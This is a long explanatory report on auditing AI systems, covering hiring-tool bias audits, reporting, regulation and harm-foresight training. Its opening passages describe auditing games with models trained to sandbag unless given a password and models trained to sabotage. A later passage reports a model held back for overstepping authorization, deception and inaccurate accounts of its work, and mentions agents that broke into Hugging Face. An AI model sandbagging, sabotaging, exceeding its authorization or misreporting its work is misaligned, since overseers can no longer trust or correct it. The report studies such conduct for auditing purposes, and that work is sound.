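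A harder exercise included healthy models as decoys. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, gave five models to a team of three or four auditors at the UK AI Security Institute and its partners. Some of the models did worse in tests unless the prompt contained a password. The auditors had 160 person-hours to study transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal workings, then another 80 in which they could also retrain the models. They could not reliably tell the faulty models from the healthy ones, partly because the organisers had given the models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, which made healthy ones look suspicious.

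Retraining was the most useful technique. Retraining a faulty model on a single correct answer restored its full performance, but it sometimes also improved models without the fault. A developer could therefore use retraining to measure a model's abilities more fairly, even without knowing whether the model had been underperforming.

The audit of the Anthropic saboteurs went better. One researcher, working with an automated auditing agent, correctly identified three saboteurs and two healthy models within two hours. But the agent's summary and average scores revealed only one saboteur. The agent had recorded clear sabotage by the other two in individual transcripts, but these cases had little effect on the averages over thousands of transcripts. The researcher found them by reading the worst-scoring transcripts. The test was easy in one respect because Treutlein and colleagues had not trained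 the saboteurs to hide what they were doing.

The planted fault needs checking too. *AuditBench* (2026) provides 56 models for comparing auditing tools, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 of these models and found that only 7 clearly showed their planted behaviour. To pass, a model had to show the behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and much more often than an unaltered model did. An auditor who finds nothing in one of the other six may have made no mistake.

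Planted faults can also be easier to find than natural ones. In *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026), AI models searched a software project's files for statements that were wrong or out of date. Claude Sonnet 5.5 found 80% of the planted errors on average, but only 49.6% of the 47 real ones. Nine runs with three models all missed the same 12 real errors. For an employer, a 75% success rate in a planted-fault exercise is therefore better treated as an optimistic estimate of the rate for real faults.

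### Purpose and power

Some critics object that a clean result can be correct but irrelevant. Ragnedda and Ruiu argue that an audit that begins after an institution has chosen a system's objective may certify an unequal policy, as an accuracy check would have certified the health algorithm that predicted costs instead of illness. They call this risk "bias laundering", and it can arise even if the auditors are honest. An institution turns a political choice about what to predict into a technical target, auditors check the system against that target, and the institution then presents the choice to the public with the audit's authority behind it.

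Ragnedda and Ruiu want auditors to also ask who defined the problem, who controls the system, who benefits, who bears the errors, and who can contest a decision. For the screening tool, an auditor would ask why the employer wanted automatic rejections and what it would do without them. The auditor would find out whether the employer could change vendors without losing its records, and would weigh the hours recruiters save against the hours applicants spend reformatting CVs and chasing explanations. The auditor would also check whether a rejected applicant can reach someone with the authority to reverse the decision.

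The AI Now Institute, a US research organisation, is more sceptical of audits. It argues that they place most of the burden of accountability on the people with the fewest resources, may entrench the technology industry's power, and distract from structural responses. It also finds that broader "socio-technical" audits tend to have vague standards and have not worked in practice. If so, adding four questions to a form may not change much, especially when the auditor has no power to act on the answers.

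The usual reply is that a narrow audit still measures what it was designed to measure, and that equal selection rates are worth knowing about whatever one thinks of automated hiring. *Algorithmic Auditing* (Goodman and Trehu, 2023) describes audits as "uniquely helpful" in showing the concrete consequences of algorithms, and Ragnedda and Ruiu themselves call technical auditing "indispensable". A narrow measurement can also expose a bad objective, as the count of chronic conditions did for the health algorithm. Auditors have no special right to decide whether employers may reject people automatically, and Ragnedda and Ruiu agree that such decisions belong to legislators, courts, workers and the communities affected.

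This reply is a convincing defence of narrow audits, but it does not justify treating them as general approval. An employer whose tool selects men and women at equal rates can accurately report that, but has no basis for adding that the tool is fair to disabled applicants or that screening by software was a good idea.

### What each method can show

The table assumes that the evaluator uses each method competently and on the current version of the system.

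| Method | What it can establish | What it can only suggest | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code review | That the code contains a rule or uses an input | How the rule affects people | Settings, models and data missing from the code |
| Decision records | Selection rates for real people, by group and job | Why the rates differ | How rejected people would have performed |
| Paired tests | Whether changing one detail changes the outcome | How much that detail affects real applicants | Harm from features that both inputs share |
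| Simulated accounts | What the service showed to those accounts | What it shows to similar real users | What happens to users as a result |
| Volunteers' data and legal requests | What happened to the people who took part | How common their experience is | Anything the system did not display or record |
| Benchmarks | The failure rate on a fixed list of requests | The failure rate in ordinary use | Harms missing from the list |
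| Structured prompt sets | Whether replies change with the person or topic described | Whether real members of a group get worse replies | Effects that build up over months |
| Red teaming | That a particular failure can happen | Which weaknesses deserve most attention | How often ordinary users meet the failure |
| Simulated workplaces | What an agent does in those scenarios | What it would do in a real workplace | Behaviour that appears only outside tests |
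| Randomised field trials | The average effect on the outcomes measured | Why the effect occurred, and whether it would recur elsewhere | Harms that nobody measured |
| Logs of ordinary use | How people use the system, including in unplanned ways | Whether a conversation helped or hurt someone | What happens after the conversation ends |
| User reports and incident databases | That a harm has occurred, once somebody verifies the report | Which groups suffer it most | Harms that people do not notice or report |
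| Participatory audits | What the participants object to | What others in their community would object to | Faults that seem plausible to the participants |
| Planted-fault exercises | Whether these auditors can find this fault | How likely they are to find a natural one | Kinds of fault that nobody thought to plant |

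## Reporting findings and getting them acted on

An evaluation of a tool that screens job applicants doesn't help them until somebody with power over the tool acts on it. That person usually did not run the tests and may not welcome the result, so the report has to let them check the finding and make clear who must respond.

### What a usable report contains

Suppose an outside auditor has run the layout test on the CV-screening tool, submitting each of 500 past CVs in one column and again in two. The core of the report could fit on a page:

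| Part of the report | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Does a two-column layout cost applicants interviews? The employer agreed beforehand to act if the layout changed the outcome for more than 1 CV in 100. |
| Version | The tool as of March 3, with last spring's cut-off score |
| Access | The auditor could submit CVs and see scores, but could not read the extractor's code. |
| Sampling | 500 CVs drawn at random from all those received last year, including rejected ones |
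| Finding | 80 CVs cleared the cut-off in one column. Of these, 20 fell below it in two columns (25%, with a 95% confidence interval of 17% to 35%). No CV moved the other way. |
| Steps to reproduce | The formatting script, the settings, and an invented CV that triggers the fault |
| Not tested | Scanned CVs, CVs in other languages, and applicants' later job performance |
| Response | The HR director stops automatic rejection of two-column CVs within two working days. The vendor replies in writing within 30 days, and the auditor then repeats the test. |

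The vendor could truthfully describe the same result as 4%, because the layout changed the outcome for 20 of the 500 CVs. That is the right figure to compare with the agreed threshold. But the 500 include 420 CVs that the tool would have rejected in either layout, so 4% is a poor measure of the risk to a strong applicant. Giving the counts lets readers work out both percentages.

In *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024) argue that audits should use public criteria that an auditor can clearly judge as met or not met, and that auditors should publish at least part of the result. Most audits stay private, often because of confidentiality agreements with clients, and a company under no outside pressure has less reason to fix what an auditor finds.

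The line about who must respond is easy to leave out, and responsibility is often unclear. The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights found in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that developers have too much freedom to pass liability to the organisations that use their systems, even though those organisations are often less able to spot or prevent harm. In this example, the employer can stop the rejections but only the vendor can repair the extractor, so the report needs to name both. It also needs to reach someone senior enough to act, since the practitioners who run tests often lack organisational support.

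### Face analysis before and after an audit

The follow-up to Gender Shades is the best-known attempt to find out whether an audit changed the systems it examined. In 2017, Gender Shades tested how accurately products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ classified faces as male or female, using photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from African and European countries. For *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) ran the same photographs through newer versions of these products in August 2018. They also tested products from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered or named.

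| Company | Error rate for darker-skinned women, 2017 | Error rate for darker-skinned women, 2018 | Error rate for everyone, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft (named) | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Face++ (named) | 34.5% | 4.1% | 1.6% |
| IBM (named) | 34.7% | 17.0% | 4.4% |
| Kairos (not named) | not tested | 22.5% | 6.6% |
| Amazon (not named) | not tested | 31.4% | 8.7% |

All three companies named in the first audit released new versions within seven months. Two other companies, Amazon and Kairos, performed worse than those three in 2018, with error rates for darker-skinned women close to those of the named companies a year earlier. This suggests that public naming helped, but the comparison is not an experiment. Amazon and Kairos could have been improving too, since nobody had measured them in 2017. The second audit also reused the first one's photographs, and a company could have improved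 more on those than on faces in general.

Better accuracy did not settle whether software should classify people's gender at all. Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would retire that feature.

### Repaying Dutch students

Gender Shades led to better products, but to no remedy for the people the old ones had misclassified. A Dutch case went further. Dutch students can get a larger grant if they live away from their parents, and the education agency DUO checks whether they do. From 2012 to 2023 it used a risk profile to help choose whom to investigate. Students received higher risk scores if they were younger, attended vocational education, or lived close to their parents.

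The profile did not use ethnicity or nationality, but students with a migration background were more likely to match it, so investigators visited their homes disproportionately often. In June 2023 Dutch journalists reported that nearly all the accused students in the cases they collected from lawyers had a migration background, and DUO stopped using the profile.

Two audits then tested the suspicion. The accounting firm PwC examined the checks for the government, and the education minister apologised for indirect discrimination when PwC's report came out in March 2024. The non-profit Algorithm Audit studied the profile itself in *Preventing Prejudice* (2024), and later used figures from the national statistics office to compare students by origin. It needed those figures because DUO's own records did not include migration background.

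In November 2024 the government set aside €61 million to repay more than 10,000 current and former students. By then the profile had been in use for about a decade, and the first warning had come from students, lawyers and reporters rather than a routine audit. The audits showed that a pattern seen in a set of court cases held across the whole system, which the government could not easily dismiss. Repayment also depended on DUO being able to identify the people it had penalised. An employer that deletes rejected CVs after a month could fix its screening tool but could not contact the people it had wrongly turned away.

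### A release that OpenAI cancelled

An evaluation before launch can prevent harm, rather than lead to repayment afterward, if the developer will accept a delay. OpenAI had planned to put GPT-6.1 Astra into ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex, in October 2026. On September 28 it confirmed that it would not, because the model had failed to meet the company's standards in internal tests.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was less lazy than its predecessor but fell short on "staying within scope and authorization" and on how it told users about its work, the Milwaukee Sun reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*. It also showed more deception than the previous model and did not always accurately disclose what it had done. Overstepping authorization and misreporting work are worse together in an agent, because a user who gets an inaccurate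 account may never learn that the agent did something without permission.

Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI had already expanded its safety testing of an upcoming Astra model in August because it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities. The company also paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026) adds that OpenAI had delayed parts of the earlier GPT-6 Astra's development while it tested safeguards.

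This is good evidence that alignment tests can stop a commercial release. It is weaker evidence of how reliably they do so, because OpenAI chose the tests, set the standard and made the decision, and the public hears mostly about cases where a company acts. Cancelling a release also leaves the model inside the company. Jain said OpenAI wants internal development to be safe too, but described the bar for shipping to users as "extremely high". The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were in an internal evaluation, so a strict release standard would not by itself have prevented that attack.

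### Who chooses, who pays and who may redact

Outsiders have more reason to trust a favourable result if the company did not produce it. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, note that the public tends not to find internal audits credible, partly because companies rarely share the results. But a company that hires an outside auditor can still choose a lenient firm, withhold future work from a strict one, or decide what the public gets to read.

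Lam and colleagues consider an audit independent if the auditor has no contract with the company, or if the company pays for the audit under strict safeguards against conflicts of interest, as in financial auditing. Possible safeguards include banning auditors from selling the client other services, making them legally liable for false assurance, and having the government choose them. Lam and colleagues have a stake in the question, since most of them work for BABL AI, a company that performs such audits.

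METR's work on Anthropic shows how complicated independence can be. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's. It also set conditions for evaluators, including that they hold no equity in the company. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR refuses payment from AI companies and takes donations, but accepts free use of the companies' models.

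*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR's arrangement with Anthropic falls well short of independence. Model access is worth a lot of money. METR has about 35 employees, some with close social ties to people at AI companies, and Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes. Gyges contrasts this with bank supervision, which a bank cannot cancel.

METR has nonetheless criticised Anthropic in public. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the company's report on the risks of AI that automates AI research, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. One problem was a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions. In November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already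 have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. METR's willingness to disagree answers part of Gyges' objection, but it does not give METR more staff or any power to make Anthropic respond.

The November work also tested what happens when the company can edit the evidence. METR spent about 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its employees to find out whether AI was speeding up the company's development of better AI. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and thought AI itself was probably the main reason. METR cautioned that the speed-up might not extend to messier tasks that are harder to grade. Faster progress leaves less time to test the safety of each new model.

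According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that the details could help other developers move faster. METR could still state its main conclusions about risk. It had kept the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

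That right is valuable because readers at least know what kind of evidence is missing, but they still cannot check METR's reasoning. This is a serious limitation because METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and another expert might have chosen a different one. An employer's contract with an auditor could easily include the same disclosure right, so that readers can tell a clean audit from a summary with the worst findings removed.

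### What the law requires

The main audit and reporting rules differ in what they cover and in how much they ask, as of December 2026:

| Law | Main requirement | Status |
|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Independent bias audit of automated hiring tools within the year before use, with a public summary and notice to candidates | Enforced since July 2023 |
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days | In force since January 2026 |
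| New York State, RAISE Act | Large frontier developers report safety incidents within 72 hours | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Annual independent audits of large frontier developers | Law takes effect at the start of 2027, audits begin in 2028 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Risk management, documentation and an assessment of conformity before sale | Postponed to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring, and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products |

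*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describes the Illinois audit requirement as the first of its kind in a US state. State incident rules target extreme events. In California, for example, a critical safety incident includes a loss of control over a frontier model that causes death or injury. A screening tool that discards half a CV would not qualify, however many people it affected.

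The European rules cover hiring tools. They were due to apply from August 2026, until EU lawmakers agreed to the later dates. Under Article 43 of the Act, the provider of a hiring tool assesses its own system, without an outside assessor, or "notified body". Verma and colleagues describe notified bodies as responsible for checking high-risk systems, including those used in employment, but the Act requires outside assessment mainly for some biometric systems and regulated products. A European conformity mark on a screening tool is therefore not proof that an outsider has tested it.

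New York City has the longest record, and it is discouraging. For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 student investigators looked for the required documents from 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The law applies only to tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do, so outsiders cannot tell whether an employer that published neither document has no such tool or is ignoring the law.

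Enforcement has not resolved the uncertainty. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city department responsible for enforcement. The department relies largely on complaints and had received two in two years. It had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. State auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

### Whether audits should be compulsory

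The strongest reason to require audits is that the companies with the most to hide are the least likely to volunteer for them. Bommasani and colleagues could study four million applications because pymetrics agreed to share its records, which most vendors have not offered to do. A legal duty could also standardise audit results, so that employers could compare tools before choosing one. Lam and colleagues draw a similar argument from finance, where investors rely on outside auditors because they cannot inspect a company's books themselves.

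Critics worry that companies will learn to produce the document instead of fixing the system. New York City's law gives some support to this worry. It requires employers to publish impact ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity but sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can comply even if the results are bad. It also leaves out age and disability. Fines start at no more than $500, which is probably less than an audit costs.

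An audit can also end up examining the company's evidence instead of the system itself. Lam and colleagues favour having the company run the tests while the auditor checks the quality of its evidence. They argue that this is efficient and keeps auditors from judging their own work, but acknowledge that direct testing may guard better against rubber-stamping. If the company never tests two-column CVs, an auditor who only reads its files may not notice. Lam and colleagues also cite the accounting scholar Michael Power's "regress of mistrust", in which the public has to trust the auditor instead of the company, and the auditor then needs auditing too.

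Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that frontier models pose a more basic difficulty because the science is not yet developed enough to audit them. Financial auditors check accounts against established rules, but nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control, and companies do not make standard claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. Cotra wants the evidence to be open so that researchers can argue about it and develop standards. The redactions to METR's assessment show that current practice is far from this.

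Compulsory audits seem easier to justify for hiring tools than for the risk of losing control of AI. Auditors can calculate selection rates, and a regulator could require companies to keep the records, report results for each job and register the tools they use, which would remove the doubt about who is covered. It could also require a written response to bad findings. Illinois has until 2028 to decide what its AI safety auditors will measure. If they can only check companies against the companies' own safety frameworks, they may be able to confirm that a company followed its procedures but not whether those procedures make its models safe.

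## Training people to foresee harms

The people who have to list a system's possible harms often have no practice at it. For *Farsight*, Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024) interviewed ten Google employees who wrote prompts for AI applications. None of the six without expertise in responsible AI said they usually considered possible harms. For *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025) sat in on meetings at an organisation whose governance team offered templates, training and coaching, which the data scientists mostly ignored. When asked about possible concerns, one data scientist immediately replied that the project had none. Another team filled in the templates afterwards to show clients that it had complied.

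Several experiments have tested whether instruction or software can help people foresee harms better. They provide fairly good evidence that people can learn to list more harms, at least for an hour or so, but much weaker evidence that the longer lists are better.

### Farsight and the written guide

Farsight works inside the software where people write prompts. It displays news reports about AI incidents related to the prompt and uses a language model to suggest possible uses, the people affected and the harms they might suffer. Users can explore and edit these suggestions in a branching diagram. A simpler version, Farsight Lite, omits the diagram. Wang and colleagues compared both versions with a written guide that combined a Microsoft exercise with the taxonomy of harms from Shelby and colleagues.

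The participants were 42 Google employees, and 14 used each tool. They first spent up to 10 minutes listing harms that an email summariser might cause, without help. They then had up to 25 minutes to examine a toxicity classifier with their assigned tool. Afterwards, they had 10 minutes to list harms from an article summariser, again without help. The change between the two unaided lists shows what people could do without the tool after using it.

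Working unaided, people listed an average of 2.42 more harms after using Farsight (p = 0.0028), 3.00 more after Farsight Lite (p = 0.0003), and 0.14 fewer after the written guide. Practice alone probably doesn't explain the gains, because the guide's users had the same practice and did not improve. But the guide may have tired people out. Wang and colleagues suspect this is why three of its users wrote shorter lists the second time. A group that spent the 25 minutes on something unrelated would have been a better baseline.

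Wang and colleagues tested whether each group's change differed from zero, but not whether the groups differed from one another. The gap of about 2.6 harms between Farsight and the guide is large, but the gap of 0.58 between the two versions of Farsight could easily be due to chance. In their discussion, they describe the full version as more effective than the lighter one on every measure, which is inconsistent with these figures.

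The tools also changed how people searched for harms. At first, most participants started from ways the feature could fail, such as a wrong summary. Afterwards, more people in all three groups started from who might use it and for what. Farsight's users in particular began to consider people who never use the product, and harms that lead to further harms. For example, Farsight suggested that an HR department might screen job applicants with the toxicity classifier. One participant worked out that if the classifier wrongly rejected more people from under-represented groups, it would also damage the company's efforts to diversify its staff. A habit of searching this way could be more useful than any particular harm on the list, because people can apply it to their next project.

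To check quality, seven raters scored the likelihood and severity of 989 harms, with three raters for each harm. Neither average changed significantly after participants used any of the tools, but the raters agreed so little that the study could have missed a real rise or fall in quality. Their average kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity. For example, one participant wrote that a wrong summary might damage a journalist's reputation, and the three raters scored the likelihood of this at 1, 3 and 4 on a four-point scale. Four of the seven raters also co-wrote the paper, although they did not know which tool each harm came from.

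### Vivid stories for people who are not interested

Nahar and colleagues suspected that people who volunteer to test such tools already care about responsible AI. To reach people who didn't, they advertised a study about evaluating machine learning in general and screened out applicants who expressed strong interest in the topic of responsible AI. Of the 29 practitioners who completed the study, only five were already committed to responsible AI.

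The researchers used a language model to write "sticky stories" about the participants' own projects. The stories were meant to be concrete, severe, surprising, diverse and relevant. In their example, maintenance software postpones repairs to a building's accessible lift because hardly anyone uses it. The lift then breaks down and traps a disabled employee for hours. For comparison, the researchers used a single prompt to produce plain stories of similar length.

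Each participant listed harms in two tasks, each under a different fairness goal. They did the first task without stories and the second with either plain or vivid ones.

| Average per person | Plain group, no stories | Plain group, with stories | Vivid group, no stories | Vivid group, with stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time in minutes | 7.5 | 8.3 | 5.4 | 16.6 |
| Harms listed | 1.46 | 1.31 | 1.31 | 2.31 |
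| Categories of harm | 1.23 | 0.31 new | 0.81 | 1.38 new |

Participants always did the task without stories first, so it is hard to say how much the stories helped compared with having none. They may have done better on the second task because they had warmed up, or worse because they were tired. The evidence that vivid stories worked better than plain ones is stronger, because both groups saw their stories second.

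The vivid group also found fewer categories than the plain group in the first task, which left it more to find in the second. Over both tasks, it found an average of 2.19 categories, compared with 1.54 for the plain group. That gap is smaller than the figures for new categories suggest, but the difference in new categories remained significant after the researchers adjusted for the first task.

Time is a less convincing measure. The vivid group spent about three times as long on the second task as on the first, though the paper's introduction incorrectly says "10 times more". They identified an average of one more harm in those 11 extra minutes. Participants could also ask for more stories, so they spent some of the time reading, and one person spent 31 minutes working through five stories. Nahar and colleagues acknowledge that taking a long time can also indicate confusion.

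The transcripts help explain what happened. One participant, who worked on code generation, said at the start that they didn't really believe in responsible AI, and spent two minutes on the first task without listing anything. They called a story in the second task "very implausible", but then conceded that a model might work worse on code that was not in English. By contrast, several people in the plain group skimmed their stories, and one asked whether to copy and paste a scenario as the answer. The kind of story made little difference among the five people already committed to responsible AI, as the researchers had expected.

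Nobody rated how likely or severe the listed harms were. This matters especially because the researchers chose stories for being severe and surprising. A model judge classed 89% of the vivid stories and 98% of the plain ones as relevant, and the researchers found some of the vivid ones overly dramatic. An engineer who has just read about someone trapped in a lift might write down dramatic harms and overlook a mundane one, such as a text extractor dropping half a CV.

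Two months later, the researchers emailed 25 of the participants, and nine replied. The six from the vivid group described changes such as recruiting more diverse people for data collection, tightening labelling standards and adding safety checks. Of the three from the plain group, one had a vague intention to use AI more responsibly, one had changed nothing, and one had plans but had not acted on them. These replies are encouraging, but nobody checked them, and people who had changed something had more reason to answer. Nahar and colleagues draw no statistical conclusions from the replies.

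### What students learn from a template

Many organisations already ask staff to complete impact assessments, so it is useful to know whether completing one teaches people anything. In *Assessing AI Impact Assessments*, Johnson and Heidari (2023) gave templates from Microsoft, the Canadian government and the US government's Chief Information Officers Council to 38 students in a course on the ethics of AI. In one 80-minute class, teams role-played a company planning a realistic video agent. Half the teams assessed an agent for general use, and the other half assessed one for conducting first-round job interviews.

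Half the students changed their minds about which value was most urgent for the product. Their average concern about generative AI rose from 4.00 to 4.32 out of 5, and the responsibility they assigned to machine learning experts rose from 4.24 to 4.50. The study had no control group and the researchers ran no significance tests, so the changes might have come from discussing AI's risks with classmates rather than from the template.

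The students' new concerns followed the wording of the templates. Five students who used Microsoft's template added stereotyping to their main concerns, and nobody else did. Several who used the US template, the only one with a question about children, began to worry about them. A template can therefore direct people's attention to a harm they would have missed, but it may do little to help them notice harms its designers left out. One student complained that the Canadian template had no question about accessibility, or about which groups a system might harm disproportionately. The Canadian government has since added questions on accessibility.

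Some of the students' other criticisms would apply in a company too. The students found that yes-or-no questions hid important details, and that they had to guess many of the answers early in a project. The Canadian form calculates a risk score, and one student wanted to see which other answers would have lowered it. That could help a team improve its design, but the team could also use it to choose answers that lower the score without improving the design.

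People can also learn foresight by studying past incidents. *The AI Incident Database as an Educational Tool* (2023) argues that practitioners who don't know about past harms fail to imagine similar ones in new systems. According to *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), students who used the database in an undergraduate machine learning course gained a better understanding of AI harms and a greater sense of urgency.

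*RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) describes a tool that finds past incidents relevant to a new product. For a digital wallet, it suggested a case in which users of a chatbot service could see other people's private conversations. After using the tool, 21 participants revised their risk assessment plans and rated the new versions higher on all 11 measures, including completeness and rigour. But the study had no control group, and people who have just revised a plan tend to think they have improved it.

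### Easy to use or effective

Berman, Goyal and Madaio (2024), in *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools*, examined how researchers test tools of this kind. They distinguish usability, efficacy and effectiveness. Usability is how easily people can use a tool. Efficacy is whether it can produce the desired result under ideal conditions, such as in a laboratory. Effectiveness is whether it produces that result when people use it in a particular real-world setting.

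They analysed 37 publications about 27 tools, including software toolkits, workshop guides and documentation templates. Only four publications directly discussed effectiveness, and most evaluations focused on usability. The researchers chose the tools for variety, so four in 37 is not a reliable estimate for the whole field. They searched in late 2022, before the Farsight and sticky-stories papers came out.

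A tool for foreseeing harms can be easy to use but useless, and it may need to be slightly annoying to work. If a form for the CV-screening tool takes two minutes and fits the engineers' routine, they may like it because it doesn't make them reconsider anything. Many evaluations also observe one person working alone, but in practice an engineer who learns to spot a harm may still need a manager's permission to spend a week fixing it.

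Berman and colleagues recommend writing out a theory of change, the chain of steps by which a tool is supposed to achieve its goal, and testing each step if possible. For a course on foreseeing harms, the steps might be that engineers list more of the harms that matter, the team tests for them, someone fixes the problems, and fewer applicants are harmed. The Farsight experiment measured the length of the lists and tried to measure their quality. The sticky-stories follow-up covered the later steps, but only nine people replied. Both are mainly studies of efficacy, but they are still more informative than a survey of whether people enjoyed the tool.

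### Whether a longer list is a better one

There is a good case for encouraging long lists of potential harms, because a team can discard a bad suggestion in seconds but won't test for a harm that nobody listed. Even bad suggestions can be useful. For example, Farsight sometimes suggested that scammers might use a maths tutor to explain investment schemes to their victims. Some participants thought this was unrealistic, but others found that such far-fetched ideas helped them think of new uses.

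But counting harms rewards people for splitting one harm into three or adding improbable ones. For this reason, Nahar and colleagues did not consider their raw counts very meaningful and preferred to count categories. Category counts are harder to inflate, but a person can cover five categories with trivial harms and miss the harm that ruins someone's career. Long lists also use up people's attention. One Farsight user warned that "people have an empathy quota", and others felt anxious or overwhelmed because the tool did not tell them what to do about the harms.

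Participants listed about four more harms while using Farsight than with the written guide, but they could include harms that the language model had written. A longer list is useful to a team with a deadline, but it isn't evidence that participants learned to foresee harms themselves. *Privy* (2025), which describes a tool for finding privacy risks, cites research suggesting that automation can make people, especially junior staff, think less critically and lose skills.

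Some experiments have measured quality as well as quantity. In *RiskRAG* (2025), 115 developers, designers and media professionals worked with two kinds of report on an AI model's risks, in random order. This avoids the main weakness of the sticky-stories design. With the new kind of report, developers and designers named more risks and scored higher on the quality of their work. For *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (2026), researchers recruited a pool of 90 people with legal or AI engineering jobs to rate ideas. With outside raters, researchers don't have to judge their own experiment, but the raters may still disagree about what is likely or severe.

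A stronger test would compare the lists with the harms that later occurred. Suppose two engineers list possible harms from the CV-screening tool, and ten harms are discovered over the following year.

| | Engineer A | Engineer B |
|---|---|---|
| Harms listed | 8 | 30 |
| Listed harms that occurred | 5 | 6 |
| Share of the ten harms foreseen | 50% | 60% |
| Share of the list that occurred | 63% | 20% |

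B foresaw one more harm than A, but B's list contains 22 more entries. If each entry takes a day to investigate, the employer would spend 22 extra days to catch that harm. This would be worth it if the harm was the two-column fault, which could keep many qualified people from getting an interview, but probably not if it was a confusing button. A fair score would therefore have to reflect severity as well as the number of correct predictions.

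Such a measure would also need a way to discover harms independently of the lists, because otherwise evaluators would mostly find what they had already thought of. Public incident databases would not be enough because they miss harms that nobody noticed or reported. Complaints, surveys of applicants and independent audits would fill some of the gaps. The researchers would have to decide in advance whether near misses count. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) explains that the database counts near misses as incidents but records harms that have yet to occur separately, as "issues".

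Someone then has to decide whether a prediction matches an event. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, provides rules that could help. Coders record whether a harm first arose in the system's own behaviour, in people's use of it, or in wider systems such as the labour market, and whether it came from intended use or misuse. Researchers could code predictions in the same way, without knowing who had received training. They would also need to require engineers to specify who would be harmed and how, because a prediction of "bias" alone could match almost any incident.

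A harder problem is that preventing a harm can make a correct prediction look like a false alarm. If an engineer predicts the two-column fault and the employer repairs the extractor, the harm never happens. Researchers could avoid this by keeping the lists secret until the study ends, but it would be wrong to withhold a warning that could protect real applicants.

Researchers could get around this by using systems whose history is already known. They could describe a system as it appeared before launch, ask trained and untrained people to list its possible harms, and compare the lists with the harms that followed. They would need obscure or recent cases, since many participants would recognise the UK's 2020 exam algorithm and a language model's training data may include accounts of it. They would also need many cases, because even a well-judged prediction can turn out wrong in a single case.

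## Training people to run tests and audits

An engineer who foresees that a CV-screening tool might undervalue women still has to check whether it does, and may then have to build a better one. Few experiments have tested whether training can teach people to do this. The most informative one assessed the algorithms engineers built rather than their ability to list harms.

### Four hundred engineers and a biased dataset

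*Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment in which about 400 machine learning engineers each wrote an algorithm to predict people's maths scores from biographical details of the kind found on a job application. About 80% of the engineers were taking a machine learning bootcamp at a university, where the task was graded homework. The rest were freelancers. Each algorithm predicted scores for 20,000 people who were not in the training data, giving 8.2 million predictions in total. The researchers could check these against people's actual results on an international test of adult skills, rather than against opinions of their maths ability.

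They randomly assigned the engineers to four groups:

| Training data | Extra help |
|---|---|
| Biased | None |
| Representative | None |
| Biased | A non-technical reminder that algorithms can be biased |
| Biased | The same reminder, plus a short, jargon-free paper on correcting for unrepresentative data |

*Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill and Dell'Acqua, 2019), the trial's public registration, calls the biased data a "dataset of convenience". It consisted of people who fitted stereotypes about who is good at maths, which made women look weaker than they are. Employers often have a similar problem, because they only know how well the people they hired perform.

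Biased data was the main cause of biased predictions, and engineers with representative data produced less biased algorithms. About a third of that improvement came from the engineers' behaviour. Those with better data worked longer and responded more to rewards for accuracy, probably because an extra hour of work achieved more. An employer with a fixed budget might therefore reduce bias more by collecting better data than by teaching engineers to cope with bad data.

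The reminder made predictions more accurate, but mostly by reducing variance (scatter) and not bias (error in a consistent direction). To see the difference, suppose a woman's true score is 270, and five engineers' algorithms each predict it:

| | Five predictions | Average | Bias | Variance | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without a reminder | 220, 240, 250, 260, 280 | 250 | −20 | 400 | 800 |
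| With a reminder | 240, 245, 250, 255, 260 | 250 | −20 | 50 | 450 |

The last column is the bias squared plus the variance. In this invented example, the reminder nearly halves the error, but the algorithms still underrate her by 20 points on average. A company that measured only accuracy would think the reminder had fixed the bias.

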